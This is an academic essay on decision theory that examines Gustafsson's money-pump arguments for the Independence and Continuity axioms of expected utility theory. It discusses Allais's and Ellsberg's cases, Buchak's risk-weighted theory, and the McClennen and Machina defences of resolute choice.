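The argument uses the same six premises as the argument for Acyclicity. It doesn't need Completeness or Transitivity, and it assumes nothing about how the contestant should feel about risk. But it needs Decision-Tree Separability to rule out more considerations. In considering their last offers, Mr. S. must ignore a post that he has turned down, while the contestant must ignore the 89 balls that the host might have drawn but didn't. Someone could accept that declined options are irrelevant and still think that it matters what risks she has run. Mark Machina defends people who violate Independence on this ground, and Edward McClennen defends them by allowing them to stick to a plan.

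### A pump for Allais's own choices

Allais's original case doesn't include the contestant's preference for $1M over a 10/11 chance of $5M, and Gustafsson's Constant-Outcomes Money Pump works without it. The pump adapts an argument Howard Raiffa made in the 1960s, in which the agent didn't end up paying for something he could have kept.

A second contestant has only the two preferences that Allais asked about, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3, and in each case she would pay $2 to get the lottery she prefers. She holds a package that gives her L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the host offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, he tosses the coin and, before drawing a ball, offers her a swap for $2. After heads, he offers L4 in exchange for L3, and after tails, L1 for L2. She would accept either swap.

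| What she does | Heads | Tails | Overall chances | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses every offer | L3 | L2 | 5% of $5M, 50% of $1M, 45% of nothing | None |
| Pays at the start | L3 | L2 | 5% of $5M, 50% of $1M, 45% of nothing | $1 |
| Refuses at the start, then swaps | L4 | L1 | 5% of $5M, 50% of $1M, 45% of nothing | $2 |

The swaps don't change her overall chances of winning each prize. Before the coin is tossed, she sees that she would be paying $2 just to rearrange which prizes go with heads and which with tails. But she knows she would pay it once she had seen the coin, so she pays $1 to avoid the offers.

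The extra premise is a dominance principle: a rational agent prefers one prospect to another if each outcome of the first can be paired with an equally likely outcome of the second that is a soured version of it. The contestant must therefore prefer losing $1 to losing $2 when everything else has the same chances. It's hard to see why caution about risk would lead anyone to disagree. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences, accepts an even stronger principle.

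Unlike the dominance principle in the gambles argument for Transitivity, this premise is also acceptable to someone who cares only about the chances.

The Constant-Outcomes pump is therefore a good argument against the common answers to Allais's problem, if the contestant must judge each later offer by what she can still get. She could avoid the loss by judging the swaps as she did before the coin landed, when they seemed worth nothing, but she would then have to turn down a trade she now prefers.

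### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's counterexample replaces known chances with unknown ones. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black. But they would rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

Within each pair, both bets pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn. Changing this shared payoff from nothing to $100 reverses the preference, as changing the prize on balls 12–100 did for Allais. No definite estimate of the number of black balls fits both answers, because the first suggests there are fewer black balls than red and the second suggests there are more.

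Gustafsson uses the same pump here. If the coin lands heads, the agent holds the bet on red or yellow, and if it lands tails, the bet on black. She would pay to swap the first for a bet on black or yellow and the second for a bet on red. Suppose the chances of red, black and yellow are r, b and y. Her original package wins with probability ½(r + y) + ½b, and the package after the swaps wins with probability ½(b + y) + ½r. Since the three chances add up to 1, both packages have an even chance of winning $100, whatever the urn contains, and she would pay $2 to exchange one for the other.

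The theorem may not cover the urn, because a prospect is a distribution with definite probabilities and the agent may have none for black. Hammond treats Ellsberg's preferences as violations of Savage's sure-thing principle, which is roughly the counterpart of Independence for events with unspecified probabilities.

### Weak and strong versions

Gustafsson distinguishes several conditions that go by the name of Independence. They differ in strength, and the arguments for them need different premises.

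| Version | Condition, for every p strictly between 0 and 1 | Premises needed beyond those for Acyclicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | If X ≻ Y, then not YpZ ≻ XpZ | None |
| Constant outcomes | If XpU ≻ YpU, then not YpV ≻ XpV | The dominance principle in the coin-toss pump |
| Strong | If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ | Completeness, Transitivity and a stochastic dominance principle |
| Biconditional | X ⪰ Y if and only if XpZ ⪰ YpZ | The premises for the strong version, and that any souring makes a prospect less preferred |

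The pump against the first contestant establishes only the weak version of Independence, which says that mixing two prospects with a third mustn't reverse a preference between them. The expected utility theorem needs the strong version, which also says that mixing mustn't turn the preference into indifference or incomparability.

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) shows that the difference matters by constructing Cancelling Utility Theory, which satisfies the weak version and the other three axioms but isn't a form of expected utility theory. In this theory, every outcome is good, neutral or cancelling. The value of a prospect is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. A good outcome for certain has value 1 and a neutral one has value 0, so the agent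 prefers the good outcome. If each is mixed equally with a cancelling outcome, the first mixture has value 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The second would have value −0.5, which the theory raises to 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between the mixtures, although only the first offers any chance of a good outcome.

Gustafsson uses this theory to show what the weak version allows, though he doesn't think anyone should follow it. An agent may prefer A to B but stop caring about the difference once there is some chance of getting C instead. The pump can't make such an agent pay. If the agent starts with B mixed with C, it foresees that it would swap B for A if given the chance, but it likes the resulting mixture as much as the one it holds, so it has no reason to pay to prevent the swap.

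To rule out these ties, Gustafsson turns them into reversals. Suppose that A ≻ B but ApC ~ BpC.

1. Since the agent prefers A to B by some margin, it also prefers a slightly soured A− to B.
2. By stochastic dominance, it prefers ApC to A−pC, because they differ only in that A−pC gives a worse prize with probability p.
3. It is indifferent between BpC and ApC, so by Transitivity it prefers BpC to A−pC.

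The agent now prefers A− to B, but BpC to A−pC, so the Independence Money Pump works. A similar argument applies to an agent who is indifferent between A and B but prefers ApC to BpC, which completes the case for the biconditional version of Independence.

The stochastic dominance principle is plausible because it requires only that a better prize make a lottery better when all the chances stay the same. Cancelling Utility Theory looks absurd because it violates this principle. Completeness and Transitivity are more doubtful premises. The argument relies on Completeness to handle the remaining case, in which the agent prefers A to B but has a preferential gap between ApC and BpC. In 2020, Gustafsson acknowledged that this was a problem, since money-pump arguments seemed unable to establish Completeness. In his 2022 book, he tries to establish it with the Precaution Money Pump. If rationality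 doesn't require the caution behind that pump, the case for the strong version is incomplete too.

The case for Independence also risks circularity. One of Gustafsson's two arguments for Transitivity assumes that a gamble is better if it is better in one event and never worse. Let XpZ be a gamble that gives X in an event with probability p and Z otherwise, and let YpZ give Y in that same event and Z otherwise. If X ≻ Y, the assumption implies XpZ ≻ YpZ, which is the strong version of Independence. Accepting this argument for Transitivity therefore makes a further pump for Independence unnecessary, and people who doubt Independence have a reason to reject the argument. To avoid the circle, Gustafsson has to rely on the argument from small charges, which appeals to caution when a charge doesn't break a tie.

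The weak version doesn't have these problems, and it already rules out the first contestant's preferences. The case for it is about as strong as the case against cyclic preferences, except that it relies more on Decision-Tree Separability.

### The same conclusion without an exploiter

The argument works without the payment. Gustafsson's 2020 paper removes the first offer and leaves only the draw and the choice that may follow it. The contestant holds L4, and if the host draws one of balls 1–11, she may swap her 10/11 chance of $5M for $1M. Before the draw, she prefers the plan to refuse the swap, because it gives her L4 rather than L3. After the draw, she prefers to accept. Whatever she does, she follows a plan even though at some point she prefers another available plan.

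This version needs only Preferential Invulnerability and the principle that a rational agent never follows a plan while preferring another available plan. It doesn't need backward induction or any assumption about small payments. One could object that there is nothing to choose before the draw. Gustafsson replies that plans cover later choices too, and that we can add an earlier choice if necessary. The contestant might still say that before the draw she could only hope to refuse the swap, since she would decide later, on the preferences she had then. The pump meets this objection because it lets her act before the draw, by paying.

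In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) had already derived Independence from consistent behaviour across decision trees. His basic idea is that only the consequences of acts matter. If two trees offer the same possible consequences, an agent should choose the same ones in both. The agent should also act in the later part of a tree as it would if the tree had started there.

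Suppose an agent prefers A to B. In the first tree, it gets C with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses between A and B. It chooses A, which results in the lottery ApC. In the second tree, it chooses between ApC and BpC at the start. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so it must choose ApC, and only ApC, in the second tree as well. It therefore prefers ApC to BpC.

Hammond's derivation reaches the strong version in one step, because his consistency condition requires more than avoiding losses. The agent who prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC always ends up with ApC in the first tree but sometimes picks BpC in the second. Hammond forbids this difference in behaviour, even though the agent never ends up with something it likes less than what it could have had.

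Hammond's approach also makes Completeness easier to obtain. In his 2022 restatement, an agent facing two options must find at least one of them acceptable, and if it finds both acceptable, Hammond counts it as indifferent. On that definition, every agent has complete preferences, and the gap in Ms. T.'s preferences would count as a violation of Transitivity, with two ties and one strict preference. Hammond's theorem rules out such violations too, but only for agents whose behaviour is consistent across all the decision trees.

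According to Levi, Hammond thought much of the controversy over Independence would end once people saw what followed from valuing acts by their consequences. The controversy continues because a person can care only about consequences and still deny that her choices late in a decision tree should match her choices in a new tree that starts at that point. For example, the contestant may think the risk of drawing one of the other 89 balls was part of what she chose.

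Jerry Green's 1987 argument had a narrower target. He took the other axioms for granted and asked whether people who violate Independence would make book against themselves, that is, accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Such an argument can't persuade someone who also rejects Completeness. The Independence Money Pump works on such a person as long as she has the two strict preferences it uses.

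### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak develops a detailed alternative to expected utility theory that makes Allais's preferences rational. Expected utility theory can explain caution only through the utilities of outcomes, as when a second million adds less utility than the first. Buchak thinks people may also reasonably care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread, including how bad the worst one is. She represents this with a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a weight.

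To evaluate a gamble, order its outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is certain to get at least. Then add each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting that improvement or something better:

u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of xᵢ or better) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], with the sum running from i = 2 to n

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² gives improvements less weight than their probabilities, especially when the improvements are unlikely. John Quiggin, and later Tversky and Kahneman, had used closely related formulas to describe how people choose, but Buchak defends hers as an account of how they may rationally choose.

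Suppose that $0 has utility 0, $1M has utility 1 and $5M has utility 2. With r(p) = p², L2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. The table gives the values of all four lotteries.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L4 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

Someone who maximises expected utility with these numbers chooses L2 and L4. The risk-weighted agent chooses L1 and L4, as many people do when asked Allais's questions. A 1% risk of getting nothing reduces a gamble's value more for her than for an expected-utility maximiser, because it lowers the weight she gives the first million from 1 to 0.9801.

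Unlike the contestant who preferred $1M, she prefers a 10/11 chance of $5M, which she values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to a sure $1M, which she values at 1. But this preference exposes her to the Independence Money Pump from the other side. Suppose she holds L1, and the host announces that if he draws one of balls 1–11, he will offer her a 10/11 chance of $5M in place of her million. She would accept, so unless she prevents the offer she effectively has L2, which she values at 0.9901. If her utility rises in proportion to money up to $1M, she will pay any amount below $9,900 to prevent it. She could have kept the full million without paying, by declining the offer.

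The problem doesn't depend on these numbers. Risk-weighted preferences are complete and transitive, and Buchak accepts stochastic dominance. If small payments make only small differences to utility, Gustafsson's souring argument can turn any violation of strong Independence into a violation of the weak version. Buchak's agents therefore can't avoid exploitation by violating only the part of Independence that the basic pump doesn't cover.

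An agent can block the pump by following a plan she has adopted even if she would now prefer not to, an approach for which Gustafsson cites Buchak's book. The agent with L1 would plan to refuse the swap and then refuse it, keeping her million and paying nothing.

Gustafsson replies that refusing would be irrational, because she would be acting against her preference at the moment of choice. The descriptions of the outcomes already include everything she cares about. If she still prefers the 10/11 chance of $5M given all that, she has no remaining reason to choose the million. The plan made sense before the draw because it protected her from exchanging a sure million for a gamble with a 1% risk of nothing. Once the host has drawn one of balls 1–11, she values the million the plan gives her at 1 and the 10/11 chance of $5M at 1.65.

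The reply is convincing if Buchak's agent should judge the swap as a new gamble. But she cares about how outcomes are distributed across the whole gamble, which before the draw included 89 balls on which the swap would make no difference. She can describe refusing the swap as completing the gamble she chose. Buchak's theory assigns one value to the gamble before the draw and another to what remains afterwards, and the formula alone doesn't determine which value should guide her.

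## Testing the case for Continuity

In an example Gustafsson takes from the economist Armen Alchian, Vera prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death. But she won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. Her preferences can satisfy the other three axioms, but they violate Continuity, which requires her to accept some small enough chance of death for the second bar.

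In general, suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. If she satisfies the other axioms, she can violate Continuity only by being a pessimist like Vera, who prefers B to every lottery between A and C, however likely A is, or an optimist, who prefers every such lottery to B, however unlikely A is. Completeness rules out a preferential gap between B and a lottery. If the agent is indifferent between B and a 90% chance of A, Transitivity and Independence make a 91% chance better than B and an 89% chance worse, which is enough to satisfy Continuity.

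### Why Vera never pays for nothing

The contestant in the Independence Money Pump preferred one plan before the draw and another after it, and the host charged her for the conflict. Vera has no such conflict if she satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and the biconditional version of Independence. If she would prefer one option to another at a later choice, she already prefers a plan that includes the first option to an otherwise identical plan that includes the second. So if she reasons backward through a finite series of offers, she arrives at a plan that she likes at least as much as every other available plan. Walking away is one of the available plans, and she prefers it to any soured version of itself, so she never ends up with a soured version.

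Gustafsson gives the example of Stochastic Leximin, citing an unpublished paper by Kacper Kowalczyk. Someone who follows this rule prefers whichever prospect has the smaller chance of the worst outcome. If the chances are equal, they compare the chances of the next-worst outcome, and so on. Their preferences satisfy the other three axioms and violate Continuity, but no money pump can impose a sure loss on them.

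An exploiter can still get money out of Vera, but she always gets something in return, even if only a tiny reduction in her chance of dying.

### A dollar for almost nothing

Suppose the second candy bar is worth more than a dollar to Vera. She has two bars and a one-in-a-billion chance of sudden death, and someone offers to remove the risk for $1. If she pays, she has two bars and a dollar less, which she prefers to having one bar. She also prefers one bar to two bars with any risk of death, so by Transitivity she prefers paying to keeping the risk, and she pays.

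She would also pay $1 to remove any smaller risk. The table compares her with an expected-utility maximiser who would pay at most $1 to remove the one-in-a-billion risk.

| Risk of death removed | Vera pays | Payment divided by risk | The expected-utility maximiser pays at most about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a billion | $1 | $1 billion | $1 |
| One in a trillion | $1 | $1 trillion | A tenth of a cent |
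| One in a quadrillion | $1 | $1 quadrillion | A ten-thousandth of a cent |

Gustafsson calls this the Lexi-Pessimist Pump. As the risk shrinks, Vera becomes more likely to have paid a dollar for two candy bars she would have enjoyed anyway.

His Lexi-Optimist Pump works on someone like Leo, who prefers any chance of living forever, however small, to an extra $2, provided he gets an ordinary life if the chance fails. He also prefers $2 to $1, so he will trade a dollar he already has for a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever. A seller who made this trade with a million people like Leo would collect $1 million, with only about a one-in-a-million chance of having to provide eternal life to anyone.

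Each near-pump involves a single offer, so neither uses backward induction or Decision-Tree Separability. But the full argument for Continuity takes Completeness, Transitivity and strong Independence as premises, so doubts about them are also doubts about the argument. For example, someone might have a preferential gap between one candy bar and two bars with a risk of death, however small the risk. Such a gap also violates Continuity, and if rationality permits it, neither near-pump applies.

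### Limit Unexploitability

Vera and Leo don't violate the Principle of Unexploitability, which the earlier pumps used, because neither is certain to end up with a soured version of what they could have kept. Gustafsson therefore adds the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. According to this principle, a rational agent who knows what decisions she faces and could keep X by walking away doesn't follow a plan that is arbitrarily likely to leave her with X soured by a fixed amount. Gustafsson allows that this principle may be less plausible than the original, but he still finds it compelling. He calls the result "almost a money-pump argument".

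One difficulty is that every offer comes with a definite probability. Paying $1 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death is no sign of irrationality, since an expected-utility maximiser would do it if she valued her life at more than $1 billion. The same is true at one in a trillion if she valued it at more than $1 trillion. But no such person would pay the dollar at every risk, however small. If Vera is at fault, the fault lies in how she would respond to an endless range of possible offers, whereas Mr. S. loses his dollar in a single series of three.

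The principle also comes close to assuming what it is meant to support. It requires that there be some risk of death so small that Vera would rather run it than pay $1. Continuity already requires this for three outcomes: two bars, two bars with a dollar less, and death. The near-pumps extend Continuity from cases like this, in which two of the outcomes differ only by a payment, to all other cases. They do show that Vera can't confine her attitude to candy, because that attitude also commits her to paying fixed sums of money. But if she ranks survival above any amount of money, she can reply that paying the dollar every time is what this ranking means. Unlike Mr. S., who could have kept something he preferred to what he got, Vera prefers what she bought to what she had.

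### Fanaticism and small steps

Gustafsson considers a similar reply from someone who prefers one outcome to another by an infinite amount. He answers that such a person should presumably pay any finite sum for an arbitrarily small chance of the better outcome, which seems fanatical. Leo would give up his savings for a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever, and then borrow to raise the chance to two in a trillion. But Gustafsson concedes that infinite differences in preference may justify these choices. He says his argument is compelling if the agent has no rationally permitted infinite differences. This is a large concession, because the main point in dispute is whether rationality permits such differences.

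Continuity also does not rule out fanaticism in general. If an expected-utility maximiser's utilities have no upper limit, then for any sacrifice and any tiny chance, some possible prize is good enough that she would make the sacrifice for that chance of winning it. Continuity ensures only that for each particular prize, some chance is too small to justify the sacrifice. Ruling out fanaticism altogether would require a limit on utilities.

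A defender of Vera can also point out that Continuity is demanding. *VNM expected utility theory*, a forum post, calls the axiom the theory's biggest shortcoming as a standard for rational choice, though it adds that the axiom isn't very limiting. On the harshest reading, you can't prefer green socks to red ones unless you would give up some small chance of anything else you value to wear the green pair. It is hard to see why a parent who refuses to give up any chance of a child's recovery must therefore be indifferent between the two pairs.

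Most people will drive to a shop for candy, and so accept some risk of dying for it, but this shows only that they differ from Vera. Her position is still awkward in practice, because almost everything she could do carries some risk of death. She would have to compare those risks exactly, and candy would matter only when they were equal.

Vera faces a more serious problem when a large loss is divided into small steps. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed in 2005 that if Continuity holds for every three neighbouring outcomes in a ranking, Transitivity and Independence extend it to the whole ranking. Suppose that Vera would lose forty years, or about 21 million minutes, by dying now, and that a second candy bar is worth the same to her however long she lives. If she would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing any given minute for the bar, she must also accept a risk of about one in 21 billion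 of losing them all. She can avoid this conclusion only by regarding at least one of those minutes as too valuable to risk for candy, however small the risk.

Vera might answer that a catastrophe differs in kind from an ordinary loss. But then two lives that differ in length by a minute would have to fall on opposite sides of the line. She could instead reject Independence, but that would expose her to the pumps in the previous section. This dilemma is a better argument against her preferences than the dollar she pays, and it doesn't need an exploiter. It isn't decisive, since someone who is sure that survival comes first may accept a sharp line.

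### Small payments and small probabilities

The money pumps for the other axioms already rely on a different continuity condition, Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which says that an agent who strictly prefers one option to another would pay some amount to get it. This condition concerns small payments, while Continuity concerns small probabilities. An agent can violate either condition without violating the other.

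| Agent | Every strict preference is worth some payment | Continuity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vera, if she cares about arbitrarily small sums of money | Satisfied | Violated |
| An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about whole cents | Violated | Satisfied |
| Someone who cares first about whole cents, and about sock colour only to break ties | Violated | Violated |

Vera would pay something for the second candy bar and something to avoid any risk of death. The agent who cares only about whole cents has no smaller amount to pay, so Gustafsson offers a probabilistic version of the condition. In this version, if an agent prefers X to Y, there is some lottery between X and a soured version, X−, that the agent also prefers to Y, and this lottery has a nonzero chance of giving X−. Unlike the original, this version concerns small probabilities. When Y is better than X−, it is one half of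 Continuity, restricted to cases in which the worst outcome is a soured version of the best.

The agent who uses sock colour to break ties violates this version too. Suppose she prefers green socks to red, red to blue, and blue to green, but would never pay a cent, or accept any chance of losing one, to get the colour she prefers. If she cares only about money and sock colour, the upfront pump can't take anything from her, although her preferences are cyclic. Anyone who wants to criticise her has to say that her unwillingness to pay is itself irrational. Anyone who drops Continuity but relies on the pumps for the other axioms must therefore keep one of the two payment conditions, and both rule out ranking one good above another in the way she ranks money above sock colour.

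They don't rule out every such ranking. The forum post *continuity axiom of vnm* describes someone who wants as many euros as possible and breaks ties by the amount of sex. If amounts of sex can vary finely, this person can give up a little sex to get the better of two options with equal money.

### How much rests on the axiom

*continuity axiom of vnm* finds nothing wrong with putting euros first. In practice, options nearly always differ in their effect on one's money, so the tie-breaker hardly ever matters. When it does, the agent still maximises expected utility, but with utilities that aren't real numbers.

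The post thinks that the axiom's real use is to rule out someone who wants only that there should have been some chance of his becoming heavyweight champion of the world. A comment on the post makes this precise by assigning the value 1 to every lottery with a non-zero chance of the title and 0 to every other lottery. But this agent doesn't violate Continuity as stated here. With only two values, he never ranks three prospects one above another, so the axiom doesn't apply to him. What he violates is strong Independence, because he prefers having the title to not having it but becomes indifferent once each is mixed with a chance of the title. (A stronger condition called Mixture Continuity does rule him out.)

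A good reason to treat Continuity as a technical condition is that no finite record of choices can prove that someone violates it. If Vera refuses a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for a second candy bar, so would an expected-utility maximiser who valued her life at more than a trillion second bars. More generally, suppose an agent maximises the expected amount of one good and uses the expected amount of another only to break ties. An ordinary utility function can match any finite set of that agent's choices if it gives the first good enough weight.

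Without Continuity, the theorem guarantees only a lexicographic form of expected utility, not a single real number for each outcome. The other axioms can hold without it. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond derives Independence first and then adds continuity as a separate assumption.

Continuity therefore matters little for predicting what a capable agent will do. It matters more for the claim that rationality requires maximising expected utility in the ordinary sense, because that claim implies that it is irrational to rank survival above every amount of candy. An agent with that ranking can satisfy the other three axioms and never pay for what she could have kept for free.

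## Checking whether the agent may stick to a plan

Vera and Leo each face a single offer, so nothing they did earlier can affect how they answer it. The other pumps involve several offers, and in each, the agent judges a late offer only by what is still possible. The arguments for Acyclicity, Completeness, Transitivity and Independence all assume this principle, called Decision-Tree Separability. If an agent may rationally stick to a plan it made before the offers began, none of those pumps forces it to pay.

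### Refusing every offer

Suppose Mr. S. enters the dean's office having decided to turn down every offer. In the upfront pump, he keeps his dollar at node 1, then refuses the associate professorship (B) at node 2 and the assistant professorship (C) at node 3. He leaves with the full professorship (A) and all his money, and his preferences are still cyclic.

Only the last refusal goes against his preferences. If he can count on himself to turn down C, then turning down B gets him A, which he prefers to B, and keeping the dollar gets him A instead of A−. The backward induction that cost him a dollar began from the claim that he would take C at node 3, so it cannot start without that claim.

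It is less clear why he would settle on this plan. Before the first offer, he prefers waiting for C to keeping A, taking B to waiting for C, and keeping A to taking B, so no plan is best. But none of these three plans involves paying, so he is safe with any of them as long as he sticks to it. Choosing a plan is easier for the game-show contestant who violates Independence. She holds L4 and prefers it to L3, so her best plan is to refuse both of the host's offers.

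### McClennen's case for resolve

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is the fullest defence of this kind of agent. He derives the ordering and independence axioms from several plausible conditions on choice over time. He then argues that these conditions can conflict, and that weakening them to avoid the conflict undermines the usual foundations of rational choice.

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, compares McClennen's approach with its rivals using an example from Hammond. Someone is thinking of trying an addictive drug. His first choice is to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, his second is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to go on. If he is myopic, he starts and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, meaning he reasons by backward induction,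 he foresees this and never starts. If he is resolute, he starts and then stops as planned, although by then he would rather continue, and he is the only one of the three who gets his original first choice.

According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thinks the earlier self has some control over the later self, which is not completely independent of it. He also thinks the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier self's resolution when doing so gives the best result for the two of them together.

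*Connections* (published online 2012), a chapter of McClennen's book, gives a pragmatic defence of resolute choice, presenting it as a solution for agents whose way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility theory. A defender of money pumps can't easily dismiss this defence for being pragmatic. If losing a dollar counts against someone's preferences, a way of choosing that avoids the loss should have some merit.

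Hammond's example is a little too favourable to sticking to a plan, though, because the drug changes what the addict wants, and many people would trust his earlier judgment over his later one. Mr. S.'s preferences never change, so to stick to his plan at node 3 he would have to overrule a preference for C over A that he already had when he made it.

### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a different defence of agents who violate Independence. He objects to the assumption that someone partway through a decision tree should treat the rest of it as a new tree. As Lotito explains, Machina thinks that a risk the agent has already run has been consumed but is still relevant to later choices, just as what someone ate for lunch affects what they want for dinner.

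Suppose the host has drawn one of balls 1–11 and offers the contestant $1M for her 10/11 chance of $5M. If she considers only what is still possible, she prefers the million. Machina would have her put the 89 losing balls back into the comparison. Let V be the function that represents her preferences over whole lotteries, and let Y be the 10/11 chance of $5M. She then compares

V($0 with probability 0.89; $1M with probability 0.11) and V($0 with probability 0.89; Y with probability 0.11).

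The first of these lotteries is L3 and the second is L4. She compared the same two lotteries before the draw and preferred L4, so she prefers it again now and refuses the million. The table shows what happens to each kind of agent in the Independence Money Pump, assuming they all prefer L4 to L3 and the sure million to Y.

| Approach | Before the draw | If one of balls 1–11 comes up | What she ends up with |
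| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | Keeps her dollar and plans to refuse the swap | Takes the million | L3, for free |
| Sophisticated | Pays $1 because she foresees the swap | Gets no offer | L4 with a dollar less |
| Resolute, or counting risks already borne | Keeps her dollar and plans to refuse the swap | Refuses the million | L4, for free |

Lotito regards McClennen's and Machina's approaches as substantially equivalent, and in this pump they lead to the same choices. But on McClennen's account the contestant turns down a million dollars that she would rather have, whereas on Machina's she doesn't want the swap, given the risk she has run.

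Machina also has an example that involves no money. A mother can give an indivisible treat to either of her children, Abigail or Benjamin. She is indifferent between the two, but she would rather toss a fair coin than pick one of them. This already violates the biconditional version of Independence, on which a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The coin lands heads, so Abigail gets the treat. The mother now prefers giving it to Abigail to tossing again, because Benjamin has had his chance. If only her remaining options mattered, she would be back where she started and would want to toss the coin again.

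### Five ways of being resolute

Gustafsson doesn't deny that a resolute agent would escape the pumps. He argues that resolute choice loses its appeal once its defenders explain how the agent manages to stick to the plan. (A sixth way, the Conservative Approach, can help Ms. T. but not Mr. S.)

The most direct way to stick to a plan is to follow it while preferring not to. Gustafsson rejects this, as he did for Buchak's agent, because if Mr. S. still prefers C to A at node 3, all things considered, he has no reason left to keep A. Mr. S. might answer that the plan is worth following because without it he would have paid for A. Gustafsson allows that this may be a compelling reason at node 1. But by node 3, abandoning the plan would no longer lead to A−. It would lead to C, which Mr. S. prefers to A.

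Mr. S. could instead change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he prefers A to everything else the dean might offer. Refusing the last offer would then not go against his preferences. Gustafsson replies that this concedes the argument, which was also his reply to the suggestion that Mr. S. might just change his mind about the posts. The argument was meant to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that anyone who has them must go on paying forever.

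Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences is a further option at node 1, alongside paying and declining. If the tree leaves this option out, it describes a situation in which Mr. S. can't change his preferences. If the tree includes it, suppose that the change requires a month of tedious exercises, and that Mr. S. would much rather lose a dollar. Then he pays the dollar. The argument needs only one possible situation in which the preferences lead to a loss, so it doesn't matter that changing one's mind is usually easier.

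On another view, adopting a plan makes an agent unable to depart from it, just as the ropes kept Odysseus at the mast. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of what people can do. A diner who decides to skip dessert, and does skip it, could still have ordered it. Real ways of binding oneself are again extra options, which may be unavailable or require the agent to give something up.

A subtler proposal keeps Mr. S.'s preferences among the posts and adds a second-order preference for being steadfast, which overrides them. But the axioms apply to an agent's overall preferences. If steadfastness matters more to Mr. S. than the attractions of C, then overall he prefers keeping A steadfastly to taking C and giving up his plan, so the second level of preference adds nothing.

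The natural next step is to write the plan into the outcomes. At node 3, Mr. S. then chooses between getting A while sticking to the plan and getting C while deviating from it, and he prefers the first. He therefore no longer acts against any preference. The dean may also be unable to set up the original pump, because outcomes defined partly by the rest of the tree can't occur in every tree.

Gustafsson asks why Mr. S. would care about the plan at node 3. Mr. S. made the plan to avoid paying, and by then nobody is asking him to pay. Merely having decided to do something gives him no reason to do it. If we leave the plan out of the description, he prefers taking C to keeping A, as he did when he made the plan. Gustafsson concludes that caring about the plan for its own sake is irrational.

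### Sunk costs

Mr. S. might care about not being money pumped rather than about his plan. In the standard pump, he holds B when the dean offers him A−. He refuses because accepting would mean paying for something he could have kept for free. Gustafsson calls this a sunk-cost error. Mr. S. can no longer have A for free whatever he does now, just as a filmgoer can't recover the price of a ticket by sitting through the rest of a dull film.

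In the upfront pump, the dean asks for the dollar at the very beginning, before anything is sunk, so it seems that Mr. S. could refuse without making any such error. Gustafsson replies that once Mr. S. has refused, he can no longer be pumped. His aversion to being pumped then no longer applies, and his ordinary preferences lead him to B as before. He would be accepting a worse post to avoid paying for a professorship that he already knows he won't keep. Gustafsson thinks Mr. S. should regard the free A as lost from the start.

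Someone who rejects separability won't find this very persuasive. Calling the free A a sunk cost means that it shouldn't affect Mr. S.'s choice once he can no longer have it, which is what Decision-Tree Separability says. The comparison with the filmgoer is also imperfect, because staying to the end of bad films makes the filmgoer worse off, while the plan of refusing every offer saves Mr. S. a dollar.

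Only part of Gustafsson's case against resolute choice relies on Decision-Tree Separability, though the essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* claims that all of it does. He doesn't assume that past options are irrelevant when he says that it's irrational to act against one's present preference, or that a change of preferences concedes the argument. The essay's complaint is fair against the charge of sunk costs, especially in the contestant's case. She thinks that the risk she has run still matters, so calling it sunk only restates the disagreement.

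### When an outcome is a new outcome

If Mr. S. may treat "A− when I could have kept A" as a different outcome from plain A−, it's hard to see where the redescription should stop. Suppose he keeps trading round the cycle and pays the dean a dollar on each lap. We can describe each position by the complete list of trades that led to it, and give every position on his actual path a higher utility than the one before. Mr. S. then maximises utility each time he pays. We can do the same for any behaviour, so the axioms rule nothing out unless we limit how finely outcomes may be described.

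John Broome has argued that the requirements of rationality would not really constrain preferences without limits on what people may rationally care about. He proposes that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. On Gustafsson's version, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He also used this principle against the example of the traveller who would rather not seem a coward.

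The principle gives Gustafsson an answer to Machina's example of the mother, who prefers tossing a coin because she wants to be fair. It's rational to care about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. If the coin lands heads, giving the treat to Abigail is fair and giving it to Benjamin is not. The mother can therefore prefer giving it to Abigail by considering only the outcomes still open to her, without counting any risk she has already borne.

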